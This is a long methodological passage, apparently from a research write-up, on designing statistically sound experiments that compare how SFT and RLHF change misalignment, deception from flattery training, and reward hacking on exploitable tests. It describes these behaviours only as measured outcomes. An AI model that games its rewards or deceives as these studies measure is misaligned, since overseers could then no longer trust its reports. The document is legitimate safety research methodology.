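In the usual scoring method, a judge model rates each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If one judge gives a coherent response 28 for alignment and another gives it 33, the scores are close, but the response counts as misaligned only under the first judge.

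Real judges disagree more than that. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini score the same 100 completions, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.60. When Claude graded the same text again, it gave the same score 94% of the time. Repeating the grading with one judge would therefore make the scores look more reliable than they are.

Domingues and colleagues calculated Δ separately for two judges from different companies and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge being consistently stricter than the other, but it doesn't help if both judges mis-score the kind of text that one training method produces.

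A model's misalignment rate also depends on whether researchers count refusals as aligned responses or leave them out. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, gives 10 harmful answers and gives 30 safe ones, its rate is 10% with refusals counted and 25% without them. EMERGE counts refusals for behaviours such as dangerous content, where refusing is the right response, and leaves them out for behaviours such as flattery, where the judge needs an answer to grade.

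Most scoring rules also leave out incoherent responses. SFT lowered the share of coherent responses in every model that Domingues and colleagues tested, by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3 8B. If RL on the same model produced fewer incoherent responses than SFT, a comparison of the two misalignment rates would leave out more of the SFT model's responses than the RL model's.

### Prompts and conversations with several turns

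A chat template is the set of markers that shows a model where each message begins and ends. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that instruction-tuned models did worse on mathematics without their template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models scored much lower with the template than without it. Using the same template for every model therefore isn't necessarily fair, especially if the SFT experiment starts from an instruction-tuned model and the RL experiment from a base model.

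The choice of format can matter even more in long conversations, where one early mistake affects everything that follows. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software tools correctly. Across ten sampling seeds, scores on single requests were fairly stable, while scores on multi-turn tasks moved by up to about 3 points.

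Formatting had a larger effect. Three Qwen models scored 6 to 8 points higher when earlier turns appeared as separate messages than when the whole conversation was pasted into one message, even though the information was the same. Reasoning models gained another 2 to 5 points when their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation.

Liu and colleagues then compared a better prompt with RL. Qwen3 4B scored 22.7% on multi-turn tasks with the benchmark's default system prompt. Adding a few instructions about multi-turn tasks raised this to 37.2%, and RL with automatically checked rewards then raised it to 39.4%. The prompt alone produced 14.5 of the 16.7 points gained, so comparing only the first and last scores would give RL too much credit. The remaining 2.2 points are not much larger than the reported variation of 1.4 points before RL and 0.7 after it.

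RL looked much better on another benchmark, ACEBench, where the score rose from 65.4% to 77.5% with the default prompt. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains are not specific to the first benchmark. But their first RL model scored only 66.0% on ACEBench, and they reached 77.5% by retraining with 6,000 examples instead of 2,600. They also don't report the original model's ACEBench score with a better prompt.

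### Correct answers and readable answers

An automatic scorer may mark a correct solution wrong if the final answer isn't in the expected place, such as in a box. A score can therefore rise after training because the model solves more problems or because it puts more of its correct answers where the scorer can detect them.

Let C be the number of answers that a careful person would mark correct, and U the number of those that the scorer can't read. The score is C − U, so

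gain in score = increase in C + decrease in U

Here is an invented example with 100 questions. The SFT data uses a different answer format from the one the scorer expects:

| | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (C) | 60 | 66 | 68 |
| Correct but unreadable (U) | 20 | 3 | 28 |
| Benchmark score (C − U) | 40 | 63 | 40 |

SFT made 8 more answers correct and RL made only 6 more correct, but RL's score rose by 23 points while SFT's stayed the same. RL gained the other 17 points through formatting, and SFT lost its 8 because more of its correct answers were unreadable to the scorer. To find this out, a researcher would need to read a sample of the answers marked wrong or use a more flexible scorer.

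SFT teaches whatever format its examples use, so its score can rise or fall depending on whether the scorer can read that format. RL with an answer check rewards the scorer's format, because an unreadable answer earns nothing. The model can also learn the format much faster than it learns to solve hard problems. Before training, the model in the example writes readable answers two thirds of the time. If it's right 60% of the time, the readable format adds 0.6 to the average reward, and the push towards it is 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.13. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, the push towards solving it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 2/3, or about 0.03. The same format also earns reward on every question, whereas learning to solve one hard problem may not help with the next.

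Gains from formatting can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. It attributes much of the benefit of RL on a single problem to fixing the format, although RL also brought some gains that neither a format reward nor an example in the prompt could easily match. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the original model with a few examples in its prompt.

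*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an unrelated prompt raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. A baseline measured with only one prompt can therefore make almost any training method look good.

A common control is to run RL with a reward for correct formatting alone. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on model-written problems, with a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. It improved by 14% on arithmetic and 16% on algebra, significantly more than with the format reward, so formatting doesn't fully explain the gains.

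RLHF has no answer check, but a policy can similarly gain from using lists or writing longer responses if the reward model and the judge model both score them higher. Rewriting the responses from both training methods in one style before judging them would help separate style from content.

### Gains from random rewards

RL can raise a benchmark score even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only what earned the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL.

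| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| An incorrect answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. The Qwen model's gains also depended on the test. On the AIME 2024 competition, random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly did better.

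Shao and colleagues suggested that RL brought out a habit from pretraining. The Qwen model often reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. During RL, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90%.

This habit can't be the whole explanation. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Raising it to 100% would have brought the score to only 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, whereas random rewards led to a gain of 21.4 points. The answers with code, those without it, or both must also have become more accurate or more readable.

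### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues proposed that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, and 53.6% of its continuations contained the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, LiveMathBench, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

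This is very strong evidence that the Qwen model had memorised much of MATH-500. To test whether memorisation also explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and ran RL on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems differed in other ways too. They were long calculations with decimal answers, and the reward depended on how close the model came to the right number, because exact answers were too rare for an ordinary right-or-wrong check. Random rewards might have failed on such a task even if the model had never seen MATH-500.

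The RL algorithm may also have played a part. GRPO clips its updates, so it stops pushing a word's probability further once it has moved by more than about 20% in one round of training. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards would cancel on average. Clipping leaves a net upward push on words whose probability has fallen too far and a net downward push on those whose probability has risen too far. But a word with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so only the upward push can apply to it. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, including memorised answers. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the explanation, but researchers still disagree about it.

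In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the Qwen model. During RL with incorrect rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole, while Llama and OLMo got worse at both. They traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the score on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there.

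Yan and colleagues treated a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which would include questions it got right because RL had improved its formatting or reasoning. They also used MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because its scores had changed so much, but Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model could complete only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each one. Yan and colleagues' evidence is therefore more convincing for MATH-500 than for MinervaMath.

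Other results show that contamination can't explain every gain from useless rewards. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), such rewards helped a Llama model that almost never used code on two kinds of task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated mathematics problems. They used OLMo 2 models saved at different points in training. Two of these models received exactly the same responses and random rewards, one saved at the end of general pretraining and the other slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data.

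The later model started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run. The earlier model started at 2.5% and never got above 9.5% with those responses. But the later model gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, so its best run is a very misleading guide to what random rewards usually do. With responses it had written itself, the later model gained 13.7 points on average.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. One model's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but hardly improved without it. Neither version contained a real problem, so the instruction must have elicited useful behavior. A related SFT analysis with masked numbers ranked the saved models in a similar order, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to RL.

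Random rewards probably work when a model already has useful behavior or memorized material that it doesn't use reliably. Contamination is one source of such material, and probably an important one for Qwen on MATH-500. Comparisons of SFT with RL that use Qwen on MATH-500 may therefore be misleading. RL may get credit for what the model memorized in pretraining, and SFT on unfamiliar solutions could disrupt the model's recall of it, which would make SFT look worse than it is.

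### SFT and RL models under one protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many published reasoning models, using the same software and hardware and suitable settings for each model. They ran each small benchmark ten times. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. A single model's scores across repeated tests on such small benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and running a model on a different computer could change its AIME score by up to 8 points.

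Several published gains from RL disappeared. The Open-RS models, for example, had reportedly improved by 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks, but the new tests found no significant improvement over the model they started from. Other RL models improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. These are the gains over each model's starting point, or over Qwen's own instruction-tuned model in the case of SFT:

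| Model | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepScaleR | RL on a 1.5B model distilled from R1 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL on Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| s1.1 | SFT on reasoning from R1 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker | SFT on reasoning from R1 | 18.2 | 18.7 |

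Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that RL is prone to overfitting and that SFT generalises better. Contamination of the starting model could also plausibly explain the LIMR and Oat-Zero results. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question, could complete the text of 20% of the AIME 2024 questions but none of the AIME 2025 questions. RL may have made the model better at recalling the AIME 2024 answers, which would help only on that test.

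The comparison also favours SFT for a reason largely unrelated to generalisation. The SFT models learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model also trained with RL, while the RL models had to find solutions on their own. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept nearly all of their gains on the newer AIME 2025 questions, so gains from RL do not always fail to carry over.

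## How to test whether a finding transfers

Suppose a team finds that SFT on flattering answers makes a model more deceptive, and wants to know whether RLHF would do the same if the reward model favoured flattery. A single RLHF run followed by a deception test can't answer this, because RLHF might change how often the model deceives even when nothing rewards flattery. The team needs a treatment and a control under each method:

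| Method | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Plain answers | Flattering answers to the same questions |
| RLHF | A reward model that is indifferent to flattery | A reward model that favours flattery |

This crossed design pairs each training method with both the treatment and the control. The team should run all four combinations with several seeds on at least two base models, and give every finished model the same evaluations. Five seeds for each combination on each of two base models takes 40 training runs. Each RLHF run should also have its own newly trained reward model, so that the results include the variation between reward models.

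The starting model, the prompts and the testing conditions should match across methods. Even the server instance can matter, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one instance to another.

### What to decide before training

Before training starts, the team should write down the evaluations, the scoring rule, the rule for choosing which checkpoint to test, and the smallest effect that would change its decision. If nobody would change a training recipe over a difference of less than 5 points, that effect is 5 points, however precise the experiment is.

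The team should also hold back some evaluations until the main analysis is finished, because the measure that looks best in a small trial usually does so partly by chance, and some shrinkage on later tests is normal. Kaplan used SFT on harmful medical advice to make two open models less aligned, and first tried questions covering seven kinds of misalignment. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two kinds that showed the clearest changes. On the new questions, the effect on self-interest (taking resources or power that a task doesn't require) fell from about 18 points to 12.

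An easy check is to run the same evaluation twice. Kaplan did this for self-interest with 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% interval for the difference between the two tests excluded zero in 2 of them, the number expected by chance.

The plan should also include tests with the model's reasoning on and off. In one of Kaplan's experiments, three quarters of the training data was harmful. The trained Qwen model was 30.4 points less aligned on self-interest than a control trained on correct advice when reasoning was off, but only 1.2 points less aligned when it was on. RL often trains a model to reason at length, so a team that tests in only one mode might mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of the training method.

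### Comparing the two effects

Suppose the team runs five seeds per cell on one base model and gets these average deception rates, with a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds in every cell:

| Method | Control | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| RLHF | 14% | 19% | 5 points |

The standard error of each effect is 4 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 2.53 points. Dividing each effect by its standard error gives t = 4.7 for SFT and t = 2.0 for RLHF. Ten runs minus two estimated averages leaves 8 degrees of freedom, so t has to exceed 2.31 to be significant at the 5% level. The effect is therefore significant under SFT but not under RLHF.

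The experiment has not shown that the two effects differ, so it does not establish that the finding failed to transfer. The estimated effects differ by 7 points. This difference depends on all four averages, so its standard error is 4 × √(4/5), or 3.58 points. That gives a t of 1.96, which is below the threshold of 2.12 for 16 degrees of freedom.

The 95% interval for the RLHF effect runs from −0.8 to 10.8 points, so RLHF might have no effect or one nearly as large as the SFT estimate. The interval for the difference between the SFT and RLHF effects runs from −0.6 to 14.6 points.

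Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, warned about comparing a significant result with a non-significant one, and Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) include it in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. This mistake is still very common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers asking whether a treatment affected males and females differently tested the interaction only 29% of the time.

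Even a carefully planned test can wrongly count nearly equal gains as a failure to transfer. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with SFT on a model's own successful answers, and states in advance which results would count against each hypothesis. One hypothesis is that mixing easy and hard problems helps both methods. The plan rejects it if the mixture helps GRPO by more than the spread across seeds but makes little difference to SFT. A GRPO gain just above the spread and an SFT gain just below it could therefore lead to rejection, even though the gains are almost equal.

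Another of its rules is that a difference between two conditions counts only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds and points the same way on a second, harder test set. The second test set is a good safeguard. The first requirement is stricter with more seeds. With five per condition, the difference must have a t-statistic above 3.2, well over the usual significance threshold of 2.3, but with three it needs only 2.4, which is below the usual 2.8.

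Detecting an interaction takes many runs. The factor of 2 in the earlier power formula becomes 4, because the estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points when the seed spread is 4, the team would need about 14 seeds per cell, or 56 runs in total.

The team also has to choose a scale for comparing effects. Suppose a treatment raises cheating from 1% to 10% under RLHF and from 50% to 92% under SFT. The effects are 9 and 42 percentage points, which is a large interaction. But the treatment multiplies the odds of cheating by about 11 under both methods, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. Percentage points are better for decisions that depend on how much harm users will see, while odds are better for testing whether the treatment is equally strong under both methods.

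### Showing that two effects are similar

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the effects are the same. To claim that, the team has to choose a margin and show that the difference between the effects lies inside it. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits within the margin.

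In the flattery example, the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 13.2 points, so the difference could be larger than the SFT effect itself. The team can't say that the effects differ by the usual two-sided test, but they also can't say that the effects are similar.

An equivalence margin is easiest to defend when it is based on the smallest effect that would matter. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that was only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used 10 points. Four of its models scored measurably differently in the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, so their scores still counted as equivalent under that margin.

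Many claims of equivalence don't state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a model compressed to save memory performs as well as the original, and none of them stated a numerical margin in advance.

Singh also shows that similar averages can hide many differences. Two compressed versions of a Qwen model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 mathematics questions, but on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other was wrong. Singh calculates that an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. But that calculation allows for the confidence interval extending past only one end of the margin. If the true difference is zero, the interval can extend past either end, so 2,730 questions give about a 60% chance, and an 80% chance takes about 3,780.

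Comparing training methods also requires enough seeds. If the seed spread is 4 points and the true effect is the same under both methods, a team needs about 22 seeds per cell for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. A one-sided claim, that a remedy's benefit is at most 5 points smaller under RLHF than under SFT, takes about 16 seeds per cell. Few small teams can run that many, so they should usually report the interval and say which differences it rules out.

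### Questions, groups of questions and runs

When two models answer the same questions, the comparison should use the difference on each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. If both standard errors are 0.7 points and r is 0.5, accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.99 to 0.7 points without further testing.

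Related questions increase the standard error. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. In Miller's example, treating each passage, rather than each question, as the independent unit raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. The same applies to rewordings of one question, so Kaplan treated the six versions of each self-interest question as one unit.

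Using these formulas for a claim about a training recipe ignores the run-to-run spread. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this mistake inflating the units of analysis. In their example, a researcher measures ten people twice and treats the results as 20 independent observations. Similarly, five trained models that each answer 1,000 questions provide five observations of the recipe, not 5,000. The simplest analysis for such a claim is to give each model one score and compare those scores, as in the flattery example.

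A team can also pair training runs by giving the treatment and the control the same seed and data order. Pairing helps only if a seed that produces a high score for one tends to do so for the other. With five pairs, the correlation between their scores has to exceed about 0.3 to make up for the lost degrees of freedom.

### Several evaluations

If the two methods have identical effects and the team tests for a difference on ten independent evaluations, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result. The simplest protection is to name one evaluation, or the average of several, as the main outcome in advance.

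If every evaluation matters, the Holm correction controls the risk of a false positive across them. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With five evaluations and p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3, only the first two are significant, because 0.02 is above the third threshold of 0.0167.

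*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

A hierarchical model goes further by estimating how much the result varies between evaluations. For a score y on evaluation e, it can take this form:

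y = a_e + b_e T + c_e M + d_e T M + run effects + noise

T is 1 for the treatment and 0 for the control, and M is 1 for RLHF and 0 for SFT. The treatment's effect is b_e under SFT and b_e + d_e under RLHF, so d_e is the interaction on evaluation e. In the model, the values of d_e follow a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation τ. A small τ means the treatment's effect differs between SFT and RLHF by a similar amount on every evaluation, while a large τ means the difference depends on the evaluation. The model includes run effects because one unlucky training run can lower scores on every evaluation.

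The hierarchical model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which makes it less tempting to read too much into the evaluation with the largest gap. Suppose the treatment's effect is 4 points smaller under RLHF on average, the true gaps vary across evaluations with a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points, and each evaluation's separate estimate has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the errors are independent, each estimate keeps 3² / (3² + 3.6²), or 41%, of its distance from the average. An evaluation with a separate estimate of 12 points then gets an estimate of 7.3 points.

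Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have released software for fitting such models, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used it to estimate how reasoning affects scores on an agent benchmark, and the estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups of questions. For simpler analyses, *evalci* (2026) provides a library for paired, grouped and corrected comparisons.

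The analyst still has to specify the statistical model correctly. Mandujano Reyes first included the subject of each question but not the question itself, which raised the standard error of a comparison from 1.30 points to 1.57. Analysts must also decide how far to generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions.

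Adding questions to one evaluation can't replace adding more evaluations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed how consistently agent benchmarks rank models, measuring reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability across varied tasks was about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. A team comparing SFT and RLHF should likewise prefer ten short evaluations to one very long one.

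### A ladder of cheaper experiments

When an effect appears under SFT but not under RLHF, the crossed design doesn't reveal which difference between the methods is responsible. Intermediate experiments can narrow it down, and most cost less than RLHF:

| Step | Training | What changes from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT on another model's flattering answers | – |
| 2 | SFT on flattering answers that the model wrote on request | The text is closer to the model's own style |
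| 3 | SFT on the model's highest-scoring ordinary answers, with fresh samples as it changes | The reward selects the behaviour, and the samples stay current |
| 4 | DPO on pairs prepared in advance | Training also uses rejected answers, but the samples are old again |
| 5 | A short RLHF run | Training uses rejected answers and fresh samples together |

The same reward model should choose the answers in step 3, label the pairs in step 4 and supply the reward in step 5. Each step also needs its own control, such as plain answers in step 2 or a reward model whose scores don't depend on flattery in steps 3 to 5.

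If the deception disappears at step 2, something in the other model's text probably caused it. If it persists at step 2 but disappears at step 3, the model may rarely flatter unless asked, or its unprompted flattery may be milder. Step 3 is the first test of whether the model would produce the behaviour by itself. Its filtering also approximates a policy-gradient step, as shown earlier, so step 3 is the most useful single substitute for RL. If the effect appears only at step 5, it may require both rejected answers and fresh samples.

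Steps 3 and 4 each change two things. To separate the two changes within each step, a team can run step 3 first with one batch of samples and then with fresh samples, and can prepare the pairs for step 4 from the current model. It should directly test how much the effect changes between steps, for the same reason as before.

*Aletheia* (2026) used a similar series of methods, with automatic rewards, to train models that check code. RAFT, which trains on fresh samples of the model's own successes, beat SFT by 13.6% at the smallest model size and 8.6% at the largest. A method that also trained on failures beat RAFT at every size, although its samples were only partly fresh. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, had found that negative examples made little difference to forgetting. The change in method that matters for learning a skill may therefore differ from the one that matters for a side effect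 such as forgetting, so the team should compare the methods on the outcome it cares about.

Step 3 also takes relatively little memory and time. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to shorten their mathematical reasoning, SFT on fresh, filtered samples used about half the memory of RL and half the time per step.

### Controls for the RL runs

A random reward shows what RL does when the reward carries no information. For RLHF, the team can shuffle the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the size and spread of the scores but breaks their link to the content. If an effect also appears in this control, the team can't attribute it to what the reward favoured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos committed in advance to withdrawing any such result. The control also needs several seeds, because Mao and colleagues found that gains from random rewards can vary widely between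 runs.

For claims about reward hacking, the most informative control is the same environment without the flaw. Jose and Stastny ran RL on programming tasks both with and without exploitable tests. Some of their models had first trained on documents that described reward hacking favourably. The documents alone had raised the rate on one misalignment test from about 0 to about 0.9, so they also calculated the average score without that test:

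| Earlier training | Before RL | After RL with exploitable tests | After RL with sound tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.334 |
| None | 0.265 | 0.298 | – |

The score of the model trained on documents rose by 0.134 when the model could cheat and by 0.036 when it couldn't, so about a quarter of the rise didn't require cheating. RL with exploitable tests raised the score by 0.101 more after training on the documents than without it. Jose and Stastny dropped the test after seeing its effect, so these figures can serve only as a check on their main result.

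The control has to match the main run in everything except the flaw. When Golechha and colleagues described the cheats in the prompt, their control run had a KL penalty of 0.02, but some of the runs they compared with it had no penalty. Those comparisons mix the effects of cheating and the penalty. They also chose to test most models just after cheating peaked. A control has no such peak, so the plan should require testing it at the same training step as the main run.

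The team should also compare the two methods' side effects when both have taught the trained behaviour equally strongly. Kaplan's experiment illustrates why, although both of its models, Qwen and Llama, received SFT. Kaplan kept the number of examples at 6,000 and varied the share that gave harmful advice. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful medical advice, and how much less aligned it was on self-interest than a control trained only on correct advice. Qwen's reasoning was turned off, and Llama has no reasoning mode.

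| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, harmful advice | Qwen, loss of alignment | Llama, harmful advice | Llama, loss of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 15.0 points | – | – |
| 75% | 42% | 30.4 points | 26% | 18.6 points |
| 90% | 51% | 36.1 points | 40% | 26.5 points |
| 100% | 54% | 42.9 points | 53% | 30.6 points |

With 75% harmful data, Qwen's side effect was 12 points larger than Llama's, but Qwen had also learned more of the harmful advice. When each model gave harmful advice about a quarter of the time, Llama's side effect was slightly larger. When each did so just over half the time, Qwen's was again 12 points larger. The models did differ, but comparing them at only one proportion of harmful data would have given a misleading picture of the difference.

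To compare an SFT model with an RLHF model, researchers can save copies of each during training, measure how often each copy flatters on new questions, and compare deception between copies that flatter equally often. Those copies may still flatter in different ways, so researchers should also read a sample of the responses.

### Cost and what to drop first

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's RL runs, which used a 36-billion-parameter model and automatic rewards, took about 78 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the 20 RLHF runs in the full design would take about 1,560 GPU-hours, not counting reward model training, so many teams will have to scale the design down.

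Researchers can start by choosing how many seeds to run for each method. If an RLHF run takes 12 times as much compute as an SFT run, five seeds in each of the four cells (two SFT and two RLHF) take as much compute as 130 SFT runs. Ten seeds per SFT cell and three per RLHF cell take as much as 92. If both methods have a seed spread of 4 points, the standard error of the interaction rises only from 3.58 to 3.72 points. However, three runs per RLHF cell are too few to check that assumption reliably.

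The next step is to shorten long evaluations. Sampling several answers per question reduces noise, but with diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, sampling four answers instead of one halves the variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the sampling needed, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

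After that, the team can skip the middle steps of the ladder and keep step 3. It can then drop the second base model and limit its claim to the first. Using a smaller model also frees compute for more seeds, but the team won't know whether the result holds for a larger one.

The control runs should be among the last things the team cuts, because without them it can't tell the effect of the treatment from the effect of RLHF in general. Cutting too many seeds is almost as damaging. With two seeds per cell and a spread of 4 points, the treatment's effects under supervised fine-tuning and RLHF would have to differ by nearly 16 points to be significantly different, so the experiment could detect little besides a dramatic failure to transfer.
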